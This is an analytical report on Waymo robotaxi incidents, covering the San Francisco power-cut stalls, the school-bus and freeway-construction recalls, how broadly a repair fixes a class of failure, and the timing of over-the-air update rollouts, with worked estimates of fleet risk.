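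*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on behalf of the city's emergency services, disputes some of Waymo's claims. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters who reached the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews in. That car may have stopped for a reason other than the dark signals. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand, while the city's records show at least four incidents in which they moved driverless vehicles.

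Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. The city received most reports of stuck vehicles between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Cars on the road when a service stops still have to park or return to a depot, and that evening the route back could take them through more dark junctions.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because the software contained the rule that made the cars wait. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each request was reasonable, but the design did not account for hundreds of cars needing answers at about the same time.

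### How many helpers a fleet needs

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a queue can form. The average number of busy helpers is

vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

Take an invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles whose requests each occupy a helper for 30 seconds.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle asks | Once in 4 hours | Every 5 minutes |
| Requests per hour | 250 | 12,000 |
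| Helpers busy | About 2 | 100 |

On an ordinary day, ten helpers would seem more than enough, because if the cars' requests for help were independent, more than ten would be in progress at once less than 0.01 per cent of the time.

During the power cut, ten helpers can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer only once every 50 minutes. Each car spends 4.5 of those minutes driving, half a minute being helped, and the other 45 waiting. About 900 cars would be waiting at any moment, and most would be stuck within the first ten minutes.

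Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If all 829 vehicles in the San Francisco power cut had been out together, and each had asked for 30 seconds of help every five minutes, they would have kept 83 helpers busy. These rates are invented, and Waymo has not published its own. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles ask for help.

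The calculation based on an ordinary day fails because it treats the cars' problems as unrelated. One unforeseen condition can affect every car in a city at once, and the cars all respond the same way. Human drivers also hesitate at a dark traffic light, and some go when they shouldn't, but they don't have to wait in a queue for permission.

A company could keep a hundred helpers on hand for such days, but it would be paying 98 of them to sit idle on other days. It could also take cars off the road as the queue grows. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its helpers are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available or brings in more staff. Taking cars off the road works best if the company acts early, since it is hard to remove a car already waiting at a junction.

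### What Waymo changed

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. By the end of January 2026, it could mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there would take this into account at dark signals and send fewer requests. It had also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff could react sooner. It promised to revise its emergency procedures and training for first responders.

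Marking a region directly addresses the cause Waymo identified, but somebody has to notice the power cut and mark the right area. Waymo has not said what a car will do if it still asks a human for help and nobody answers for several minutes.

Fewer confirmations also mean fewer chances for a helper to catch a mistake. That loss is small if helpers almost always agreed with the car, but if they stopped one car in fifty from driving into cross traffic, the confirmations were worth some delay. Waymo records every exchange, so it must have data on how often helpers disagreed with the car, but it has not published the figure.

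Other conditions can still trap several cars together. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that crowds and road closures after a fireworks display in San Francisco left about a dozen Waymo cars stuck in traffic. Some stood so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them.

### Stopping and the emergency services

Those who defend stopping argue that a stationary car can do far less damage than one that enters a junction by mistake. Waymo says its cars wait for this reason. The recorded harm to emergency services on 20 December was also limited. San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, and its dispatch records link Waymo cars to three delayed or hindered responses. SFMTA says the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

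But one of the three was an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car had blocked its way. Staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 p.m. and again at 5:55. Another Waymo car fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach an active fire. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, while emergency calls to the city were about 40 per cent above average. The human help that stopped cars depend on was therefore in short supply for the emergency services as well as for the cars.

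SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes many more incidents went unrecorded because its staff were busy with the emergency.

Researchers who studied video recordings of driverless cars report in The Conversation that the cars' most common response to anything unusual was to stop, even for a slightly misplaced traffic cone or a driver who was slow to enter a junction. A human driver can clear up such a misunderstanding with a wave or a glance, but a stopped driverless car has few ways to signal what it is waiting for. If cars often stop for trivial reasons, as they also would after false alarms from a monitor, only a small share of stops can be defended as preventing crashes.

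The harm from a stop also depends on how many cars have already stopped. An ambulance can usually drive around one stationary robotaxi, but several at neighbouring junctions can block every detour. Stopping can therefore be right for each car on its own but a bad rule for the whole fleet. This worries disaster planners. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after the San Francisco power cut, regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake.

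Stopping is easiest to justify in the first seconds after a collision, when moving can kill somebody and waiting does little harm. It is much harder to justify when a car has already waited several minutes at a dark junction it was programmed to cross. Judging the situations in between would require companies to publish how often a helper's answer differs from what the car was about to do, since this shows how many errors the waiting prevents. Companies would also need to publish the time, place, length and cause of each stop. The same information about human drivers who break down or double-park would allow a fair comparison.

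Waymo released its totals for 20 December voluntarily but treats the detailed records of its stops as confidential. SFMTA has asked the commission to make such records public. The city could then compare the times and places of the 1,593 stops with its dispatch logs and count the stops that were on the route of an ambulance or fire engine.

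## Does an update fix the kind of situation or only the reported case?

Waymo can reduce its cars' requests for help at dark traffic lights by marking a region as having a power cut, but this does not help cars stuck in a crowd after a fireworks display. Every repair has limits, and engineers often discover them only when something happens just beyond them. Waymo has had to repair its cars' behaviour around school buses and closed freeway lanes, and in both cases the cars later made what looked like the same mistake.

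### School buses, 2025 to 2026

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and must stay stopped. Waymo's software also had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The priority-vehicle rule was old and had not caused this problem before, so this was a regression caused by feeding new predictions into an unchanged rule.

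The first known case came on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such events and found that the software gave getting out of the way priority over staying stopped for a bus. A company committee decided on 30 October not to wait for the next scheduled release, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo sent out a hotfix that removed that priority. On 2 December, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. It linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. Its chief safety officer said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025).

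Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin after a software update. The city's school district, whose buses carry cameras, had recorded 19 cases when it wrote to Waymo on 20 November. By mid-January the total was 24, with cases on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, FOX 7 Austin reported in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

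The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days. This would have guarded against every kind of school-bus error while engineers looked for the causes, but Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service a day. The company declined, pointing to its low rate of pedestrian injuries. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman paraphrased this defense as a claim to be trying very hard and to be very safe. His sarcasm is fair, because a fleet can pass stopped buses for months without hitting a child, so a low injury rate is weak evidence that the cars stop for them.

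On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a recall remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date." Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a website's account of the agency's document, reports that NHTSA lists eight citations from the Austin district but treats the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, so the size of that majority is not public. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not reached a finding.

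### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

The freeway case is similar but involved more rounds of repair. Waymo gave most of the history in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it amended on 2 July.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | How Waymo responded |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving, then added measures for freeway closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software on 16–29 June |
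| 1 October to 9 November | 11 | Added a further restriction, then left all US freeways and filed a new recall |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. The company's first measures improved how its cars recognised and responded to freeway closures. A month later, seven cars in the Bay Area entered lanes under construction in a different way, by driving between the cones that separated those lanes from the next one.

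Waymo said that, across the whole series, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone and/or had given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. When the company first filed the recall on 17 June, it told NHTSA only that improvements would follow. In the amended version, it said the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may already be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned roadworks and gave remote helpers more ways to assist a car that enters a construction zone. It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

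Eleven more entries followed in October and early November, three of them after Waymo had restricted its cars further. California's DMV barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in these events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles and that the company had still not supplied a final repair by 28 November.

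### One mistake with several causes

Waymo probably identified a real cause in the school-bus case. Incidents rose after the August release, and Waymo's explanation fits what that release changed. But other evidence suggests this was not the only cause.

| Evidence | Apparent cause | Did the November hotfix address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cars drove on after stopping, from September 2025 | The software judged that the car was blocking a priority vehicle | Yes |
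| Atlanta's schools reported cases from May 2025 | Unknown, but the fault in the recall appeared only with the August release | Unknown |
| A car passed a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 | A remote helper gave a wrong answer | Probably not |

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counted six Atlanta cases between May and November. In the January case, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It prompted a remote helper in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Changing the car's priorities would not have prevented this, because after that answer the software had no basis for treating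 the bus as one it must stop for.

If a fault causes a share s of all incidents, and a repair removes a share e of those, then

new rate = old rate × (1 − s × e)

If, for example, the conflict over priority vehicles caused 60 per cent of the incidents and the hotfix removed it completely, the other 40 per cent would continue, and to a bystander they would look like the same violation as before. The true share is unknown. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had recorded 19 cases by 20 November. But not every case leads to a citation, so the other seven may have had the same cause.

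A repair can also give a second fault more chances to appear. A car that used to drive off after a few seconds now waits longer beside the bus, which leaves more time for its reading of the lights to become uncertain and for it to request help and receive a wrong answer from a helper. Nobody has shown that this happened in Austin, but engineers should expect it when they repair the first of several errors in a sequence.

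Engineers may also identify the wrong cause. They usually confirm a diagnosis by replaying the incident with the new software. If the car now stays behind the stop arm, the change was enough to alter the outcome in that recording, but it may not have fixed the reason the car drove on. A change that makes the car more hesitant everywhere would also keep it behind the bus. To test the diagnosis, engineers can replay the incident with only the suspected input corrected. In the school-bus case, they could restore the old prediction of what the bus driver intended and leave the rest of the August software unchanged. If the car then stays put, the prediction was at fault.

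### How widely engineers define the problem

NHTSA and Waymo described the school-bus problem differently from the start. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the first investigation in October, covers traffic violations "relating to stopping when encountering a school bus", a class of behaviour that anyone with a camera can check. Waymo's recall covers a software mechanism that makes a car stop and then go because the software classifies the car as being in the way. The January case fits NHTSA's description but not Waymo's, so the hotfix could have completely fixed the problem Waymo described while only partly fixing the one NHTSA described.

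Engineers need the narrow description, since they cannot repair a behaviour without knowing what produces it. But if the company also judges the result by that description, it can classify each recurrence as a new problem and never find that a repair has failed. An earlier section defined two situations as the same kind if one repair fixes both. That definition works for estimating how much repair work remains, but it cannot test a repair, because any situation the repair missed would count as another kind. Someone therefore has to define which situations the repair should cover before the results come in.

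Waymo defined the defect in its June recall broadly, as cars entering freeway construction zones at speed. California's DMV says the cars entered active construction zones in the incidents that led to its ban, so the June repair did not cover every situation within Waymo's own definition. The company describes the later recall differently, as concerning unusual circumstances in which a car enters a closed freeway lane and keeps driving. These could be new circumstances, such as a lane closed for a reason other than roadworks, or the same ones described differently.

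In both faults, the car also gave one goal too much weight against another. With the buses, it ranked keeping out of the way above staying stopped, and on the freeway, it ranked avoiding some hazard above staying out of the closed lane. Waymo described each repair as a correction to that particular ranking. A car with ten such goals has 45 pairs that can conflict, so correcting one pair at a time may take a long while. A general rule that a stop arm or a line of cones overrides everything else would settle many pairs at once, but it would sometimes be wrong. If a lorry is about to hit the car from behind, an empty lane beyond the cones may be the safest place to go. The software would therefore need a short list of exceptions, and engineers would again have to decide what to include.

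Another weakness of the June repair is that three of its measures depend on the software recognising that a lane is closed. If it doesn't, it cannot rank the closure above other hazards and won't slow down for it. The measures for planned roadworks don't have this problem because Waymo can learn about the work in advance, but they don't help when a crew closes a lane at short notice.

### Tests that resemble the reported case

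Waymo also worked with the Austin district to collect data on buses' light patterns. It brought two cars to a car park for about four hours, where it had seven buses from different manufacturers. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," said the man who supplied the buses, according to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature.

These tests varied the bus, which makes sense if the problem is recognising the lights. The car's question to the helper on 12 January suggests that recognition was sometimes the problem. But the recall attributed the fault to a conflict that arises in traffic, when the software infers that somebody wants to get past. Tests in a car park would be unlikely to reproduce that conflict, even with many different buses. NHTSA's first investigation concerned a different situation. The agency's December 2025 request for information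 describes a car that came out of a side street on the right of the bus, passed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. Tests with a car approaching from behind or from the opposite direction would miss that case, however many makes of bus they included.

The number of tests matters too. If the two cars had passed the buses 200 times without an error, the company could have been 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in such conditions was below 1.5 per cent. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). At 3,000 encounters a week, a failure rate of 1.5 per cent would mean 45 violations a week, far more than anyone has reported. An afternoon of tests in a car park can give engineers useful recordings, but it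 includes too few encounters to show that they have fixed a fault this rare.

### What the recurrences prove

A majority of the incidents came after the remedy, but judging whether the hotfix had any effect requires a rate, because the two periods were not equally long. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November. If the later incidents ended in March, as the citations did, they cover about 15 school weeks, excluding holidays. With no repair and the same number of buses met each week, about 62 per cent of the incidents would have fallen in the second period.

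The same figures also limit how much the hotfix can have achieved. More than half of the incidents fell in the later period, so the weekly number must have stayed above 9/15, or 60 per cent, of its earlier level. That means it fell by less than 40 per cent, if it fell at all. But the fleet was growing, so the rate per encounter with a stopped bus may have fallen further. If the cars met twice as many stopped buses each week in the later period, that rate could have fallen by up to 70 per cent. NHTSA may also have counted over different periods, which would change all these numbers.

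Austin's own counts allow a rougher check. The district recorded 19 cases in about 13 school weeks up to its letter, and five in roughly the next five, so the weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to 1. The ratio of the two rates is 0.68, and its 95 per cent range is approximately

0.68 × or ÷ e^(1.96 × √(1/19 + 1/5))

which runs from 0.26 to 1.83. The true change could be anything from a fall of three quarters to a rise of four fifths. Five of the first 19 cases also came in November, after Waymo had begun its updates, and some of them may have involved cars still waiting for the new software. With so few cases, neither Waymo's "material improvement" nor its critics' claim of a failed repair can be read off the totals.

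A senior officer in the district's police said Waymo's 24 violations were "a small drop in the bucket" compared with the more than 7,000 issued to all vehicles, but that about 98 per cent of the people cited in the first semester were not cited again. He implied that people learn from a ticket and Waymo's cars had not. The 98 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a single driver meets far fewer stopped buses than a fleet does. If a driver meets 50 stopped buses in a semester and wrongly passes one in 2,500, the chance of another citation is about 2 per cent, even if the driver learned nothing from the first. A fleet that made the same error equally often and met 3,000 stopped buses a week would average more than one citation a week.

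This shouldn't reassure Waymo much, though. The argument for fleet learning is that every car learns from one car's mistake, so a repeated mistake is a failure in a way that it isn't for 7,000 separate drivers. Human drivers in Austin do set a low standard. On 12 January, five of them also passed the bus, four while the Waymo car was stopped for it.

The quiet period since March may be the best evidence in Waymo's favour. If the cars had continued at one citation a week, the chance of none in about 20 school weeks would be practically zero, and even at one every four weeks it would be only 0.7 per cent. If the claim is complete, something improved a great deal. But the improvement came months after the hotfix, so it was probably due to later software changes or better answers from the helpers. There could also have been fewer Waymo cars on the road when the buses run, which would reduce citations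 without fixing the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* says NHTSA will look for the causes of the incidents after the remedy, which should show which explanation is right.

Comparing the 13 freeway entries before the June repair with the 11 afterward is even less useful, because all 13 happened on three days. Several cars may have driven into the same closure, so the 13 may reflect only three or four independent failures.

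The timing of the 11 later entries is more informative, because they all came in the last 40 of the 138 days that Waymo's cars were back on freeways between 25 June and 9 November. If the entries were independent and equally likely on any day, the chance of this would be about one in 800,000. Even if they came from only three separate closures, it would be about 2 per cent. So unless Waymo only started counting in October, something changed in the autumn. Waymo may have expanded its freeway service, road crews may have begun to close lanes in a new way, or a later release may have undone part of the June repair. If a later release was the cause, the original repair could have been broad enough. Waymo could settle this by replaying the October entries through the June software.

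The May 2025 recall for collisions with gates and chains has led to no comparable query. Shepardson's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* reports that in July 2025 NHTSA closed a 14-month investigation that had begun with 22 reports of collisions and odd behaviour, citing two Waymo recalls and its own analysis of the data. A repair for such collisions is easier to follow up because a car registers the contact when it hits a chain. When the software treats passing a school bus as permitted, the car registers nothing unusual, and Austin learned of many cases only because its buses carry cameras.

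### How to test a repair of the whole class

A convincing test would start from the outward behaviour required of the car, which is not to pass a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Somebody other than the engineers who made the repair would choose the test cases, and the engineers would not see them beforehand. The cases should vary the conditions that could plausibly contribute to the failure, including the direction of approach, the number of lanes, the make of bus, the lighting, and whether an impatient driver or an ambulance is waiting behind the car.

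Testers have to run the old software on the same cases. If it passes too, the cases were too easy to reveal the fault, and the new software's success means little. If the old software fails in 20 of 1,000 cases and the new one in none, the repair works in cases that its makers had not prepared for. The test should also include the helpers, with realistic questions and some wrong answers, since the January case depended on a wrong answer.

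After that, the company needs a rate on the road:

rate = stopped buses wrongly passed / stopped buses met

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one bus in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten weeks of school. Few rare hazards can be tested this quickly. The bus cameras could provide an external check. They could also be used to measure how often human drivers illegally pass buses if someone counted the drivers who stopped, but at present the system forwards only suspected violations to the police.

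An average over all encounters can still hide a single unrepaired cause. If only 2 per cent of the 30,000 encounters begin in a side street, 600 encounters without a failure would show only that the failure rate there is below 0.5 per cent, a bound 50 times weaker than the overall one. The company would have to add staged or simulated encounters for the rare arrangements and publish the results for each group.

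Freeway closures are harder to test, because a hundred cars passing the same cones in one night count as little more than one case. To show that fewer than one closure in 1,000 leads to an entry, Waymo would need about 3,000 different closures. It could test these without driverless cars, either with a human operator at the wheel or by running the new software in the background while a person drives, and check at each closure whether the software planned to keep out. The test should also record how fast and how far a car would have gone beyond the cones, because Waymo designed part of the June repair to slow a car that is already inside, and a count of entries would not measure that improvement.

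## What happens while only part of a fleet has the update?

Until a car receives a software repair, it still has the old fault, even if the repair covers every related situation. People on the street cannot tell which cars have been updated. For the software repairs in Waymo's recalls, the period when only some cars had the update lasted between five days and about seven weeks. Updating every car at once would shorten this period, but any new fault in the update would also reach every car at once.

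### How an update reaches a vehicle

An over-the-air update is a software change that a vehicle receives by wireless link. Shoker, Alves and Esteves-Verissimo (2023), in *ScalOTA*, describe a process that goes roughly as follows:

1. The suppliers of the car's parts put new software in online stores, and the manufacturer decides which versions each vehicle should have.
2. The suppliers and the manufacturer sign the software. A signature is a number calculated from the file with a secret key, and if anyone alters the file, the number no longer matches.
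3. The car's main control unit downloads the software and checks the signatures.
4. It passes each piece to the smaller control unit that needs it, such as the one for the brakes.

Cars usually install updates while parked, because the control units have to restart. A failed installation is more serious in a car than on a phone, where one broken application barely affects the others. A car's control units depend on each other, so a failure can leave the car undriveable (Halder, Ghosal and Conti, 2019, *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles*).

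Many designs store two copies of the software. The car runs one copy while it installs the new version over the other, then switches to the new version at the next restart. If the new version fails its self-checks, the car returns to the old copy. A company can also use the spare copy to withdraw a bad update from the whole fleet without another large download.

A rollback restores the old version's faults, including its security holes. Shoker and colleagues list forced rollbacks among the attacks an update system must resist. A car should therefore accept an older version only on a fresh, signed instruction from the manufacturer.

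The company also needs a record of what each car is running. After the collision with the utility pole in Phoenix, Waymo identified the affected cars from its records of each car's software and map. The new software had reached all of them by 3 June 2024 and the new map by 6 June, so for a few days some cars may have combined the new software with an old map. Two components that change separately can form four combinations of old and new versions, and ten can form 1,024, far more than engineers are likely to test.

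### Why cars get the update at different times

Some of the delay is deliberate. In a staged rollout, a company updates a small part of its fleet first and the rest in steps, so it can stop if something goes wrong.

Much of the delay in updating private cars is outside the company's control. Shoker and colleagues note that a car can download only with the ignition on, and often only in Park. It may be connected for only an hour a day, so an update of more than a gigabyte can take a week over the mobile network. Fewer than 20 cars downloading at once can use up the capacity of a mobile cell. Some cars are parked in underground garages with no signal, and some owners postpone the installation.

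Shoker and colleagues propose that electric cars download updates by cable while charging. In their experiments on a computer cluster, this cut download times by up to a factor of ten. The method wouldn't help when owners decline the update.

Older hardware may not be able to run the new software. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) reports that some traditionally designed cars have over 100 control units, each closely tied to its own software, and are hard to upgrade after purchase. In countries that approve vehicle types before sale, a change to an approved function may also need official approval first, so cars of the same model can run different software in different countries.

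Waymo avoids most of these obstacles because it owns its cars and, as The Robot Report notes, they return regularly to a central depot. But the company now runs two generations of its driving system, and its school-bus and construction-zone recalls cover only the older one.

### Repair times in Waymo's recalls

If N vehicles receive an update at a steady pace over D days, the average vehicle waits D/2 days, so the fleet accumulates N × D/2 vehicle-days with the old software. The last column of the table uses this formula, although real rollouts are rarely perfectly steady.

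| Problem | Vehicles | First known event to start of repair | Start of repair to last car | Unrepaired vehicle-days during the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 444 | 9 days | 23 days | 5,100 |
| Utility poles (software) | 672 | 8 days | 5 days | 1,700 |
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | 704 days, with earlier partial repairs | 49 days | 29,700 |
| School buses | 3,067 | 44 days | 12 days | 18,400 |
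| Flooding | 3,791 | Same day | Same day, by restriction only | Under 3,800 |
| Construction zones | 3,871 | 66 days, partly under restrictions | 13 days | 25,200 |
| Police hand signals | 4,488 | About 130 days | About 52 days | 117,000 |

Fleet size does not explain why some updates take longer than others. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days after the school-bus incidents, but took 23 days to update 444 after the collisions with the towed pickup, even though it called that update "expedited". Waymo said the update had not interrupted its ride service, so cars with the old software presumably continued to carry passengers.

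Incidents can continue even during a short rollout. Waymo told NHTSA that the last school-bus citation linked to the faulty software dated from 14 November 2025, nine days into the 12-day rollout. If the pace was steady, about a quarter of the cars would still have lacked the update.

In most of these cases, Waymo took longer to start rolling out the repair than to finish the rollout. Each day before the rollout exposes the fleet to the fault about twice as much as an average day during it, because every car still has the fault.

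### Gates and chains, 2022 to 2024

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo told the agency that the fault lay in how the software detected barriers or responded to them.

NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked Waymo about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo said it had already identified the weakness and was working on it. The company improved the software in several steps, ending with a release on 7 November 2024 that it said "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. By 26 December, all 1,212 cars had this version.

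During the investigation, Waymo reported nine more collisions, the first on 28 February 2024 and the last on 11 December. None of the 16 collisions in total injured anyone. Waymo decided on a recall on 1 May 2025, four months after it updated the last car.

The collision on 11 December happened 34 days into the 49-day rollout, and Waymo did not say in its report which version the car was running. A faster rollout might have prevented the collision if the car had the old software, but if it had the new software, the repair did not cover every case.

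At a steady pace, about 69 per cent of the cars would have been updated by then. Let f be this share, and e the share of collisions that the repair prevents. If all the cars met barriers equally often, the chance that the car had the new software is

f(1 − e) / (f(1 − e) + 1 − f)

This gives a probability of 69 per cent if the repair was useless, 31 per cent if it prevents 80 per cent of collisions, and 10 per cent if it prevents 95 per cent. The old software is therefore the likelier explanation if the repair was good, but an outsider cannot assume that it was, because the quality of the repair is what they would want to find out. Waymo must know which software was involved, because it used its records of each vehicle's software to define the recall.

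A rough estimate suggests that one collision is about what such a slow rollout would produce. Waymo had 672 cars in June 2024 and 1,212 by the end of the year. If the fleet averaged about 900 cars over the 288 days in which the nine collisions happened, there was one collision every 29,000 vehicle-days. Cars still waiting for the update accumulated 29,700 vehicle-days during the rollout, enough for about one collision. A 12-day rollout would have reduced that to about 7,300, enough for a quarter of a collision. More of the nine collisions may have happened during the rollout, since Waymo gave dates for only the first and last.

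### Police hand signals, May to November 2026

TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian account of recall 26E087, describes a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled an approaching Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car drove into it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle.

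According to TecnoAndroid, the software did not retain the signal once the officer was out of view. Uber's software in Tempe had similarly discarded data on a pedestrian's earlier movements. A human driver would know that an order to stop still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer.

Waymo began sending out a repair in mid-September. It finished on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, CNA reports. The recall covers the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

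The last car therefore received the repair about six months after the crash. If Waymo had around 4,000 cars over the summer, the fleet accumulated about 520,000 vehicle-days with the fault before the rollout began and another 117,000 during it. Updating every car at once in mid-September would have reduced that total by less than a fifth.

TecnoAndroid writes that the case became public late partly because Waymo and NHTSA were still discussing how the cars should handle manual signals. This may explain the late filing, but not why Waymo needed seven weeks to update its own cars. The handling of hand signals may be easy to break, since a car that keeps following an officer's order to stop after the officer has left will block the junction. If so, Waymo had a good reason to go slowly.

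A restriction would not have helped much in the meantime. Waymo could have kept its cars away from planned events where police direct traffic, but officers also do this after accidents and when traffic lights fail. A better stopgap might have been a small software change that made a car ask a remote helper before leaving a junction where an officer had stopped it.

### When a slower rollout is worth the delay

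Suppose the known hazard causes h collisions per vehicle-day. If the rollout takes D days, the average car waits D/2 days for the repair, so the delay costs h × D/2 collisions per car. But there is also a chance p that the update contains a new fault, which causes q collisions per vehicle-day. If the company released the update to everyone at once, the fault would remain in service for T days before the company noticed and withdrew it. Staging is worthwhile when

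p × q × T > h × D/2

Suppose a hypothetical fleet of 4,000 cars has a known hazard that causes one collision in 100,000 vehicle-days. Rolling out the fix over 14 days leaves 28,000 vehicle-days unrepaired, which results in 0.28 collisions on average. Suppose also that 5 per cent of updates contain a new fault that causes one collision in 2,000 vehicle-days, and that after a full release the fault would stay in service for three days. Such a fault would cause six collisions, so the 5 per cent risk of one amounts to 0.30 collisions on average. Staging the rollout is therefore slightly safer than a full release in this example.

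If the known hazard were ten times as frequent, the same rollout would result in 2.8 collisions, and the company should release the update at once. The fleet's size cancels out of the rule, so a larger fleet is not in itself a reason to roll out the update more slowly.

The rule assumes that the update fully fixes the known hazard, that the two kinds of collision are equally serious, and that staging reveals the new fault before it does any harm. The last assumption is the weakest, because a fault takes longer to show up when fewer cars have it. In the example, a full release would lead to its first collision in about half a day, leaving two and a half days to respond. In the staged rollout, the first collision would probably occur after three or four days. After another two and a half days, the fault would have caused nearly three collisions instead of six. Staging would then prevent only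 about 0.16 collisions on average, fewer than the 0.28 that the delay causes.

So staging helps most with frequent faults. The next table shows how likely a first stage of 40 cars is to reveal a fault within two days.

| The new fault appears once in | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 20 vehicle-days | 98 per cent |
| 200 vehicle-days | 33 per cent |
| 2,000 vehicle-days | 4 per cent |
| 20,000 vehicle-days | 0.4 per cent |

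The known hazard is expected to cause only about 0.08 collisions across the fleet during the two-day wait, so the wait is worthwhile for catching the frequent faults. A small first stage will nearly always miss rare faults because they take so many vehicle-days to appear, so the company has to look for them in simulation or by running the software silently.

Waymo's school-bus fault was a rare one. Waymo had been rolling out the faulty release in stages for several weeks before the first known case, and had recognised no warning of the fault in that time. The 12 citations over the next two months work out to roughly one per 13,000 vehicle-days. At that rate, 40 cars would have had to drive for about seven months to have an even chance of receiving one citation.

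A staged rollout can also show whether a repair works, if the company chooses the first cars at random. Cars with and without the update then drive in the same weather and meet the same school buses, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the months before and after the update. But a 12-day rollout would have included only about three school-bus citations even if the repair had no effect, so engineers would have to compare something more frequent, such as how often a car begins to move while the bus's stop arm is out.

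### Restricting the cars that are still waiting

If the known hazard is limited to certain places, an operator can avoid much of this trade-off by letting only updated cars drive there. The rollout can then take as long as the engineers want, though the operator will provide somewhat less service in the meantime.

After its cars entered construction zones on freeways, Waymo began to resume freeway driving four days before it finished updating the fleet, according to its report to NHTSA. Waymo may have sent only repaired cars back to the freeways during those four days, but it did not state this in the report.

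### Tesla, October 2021

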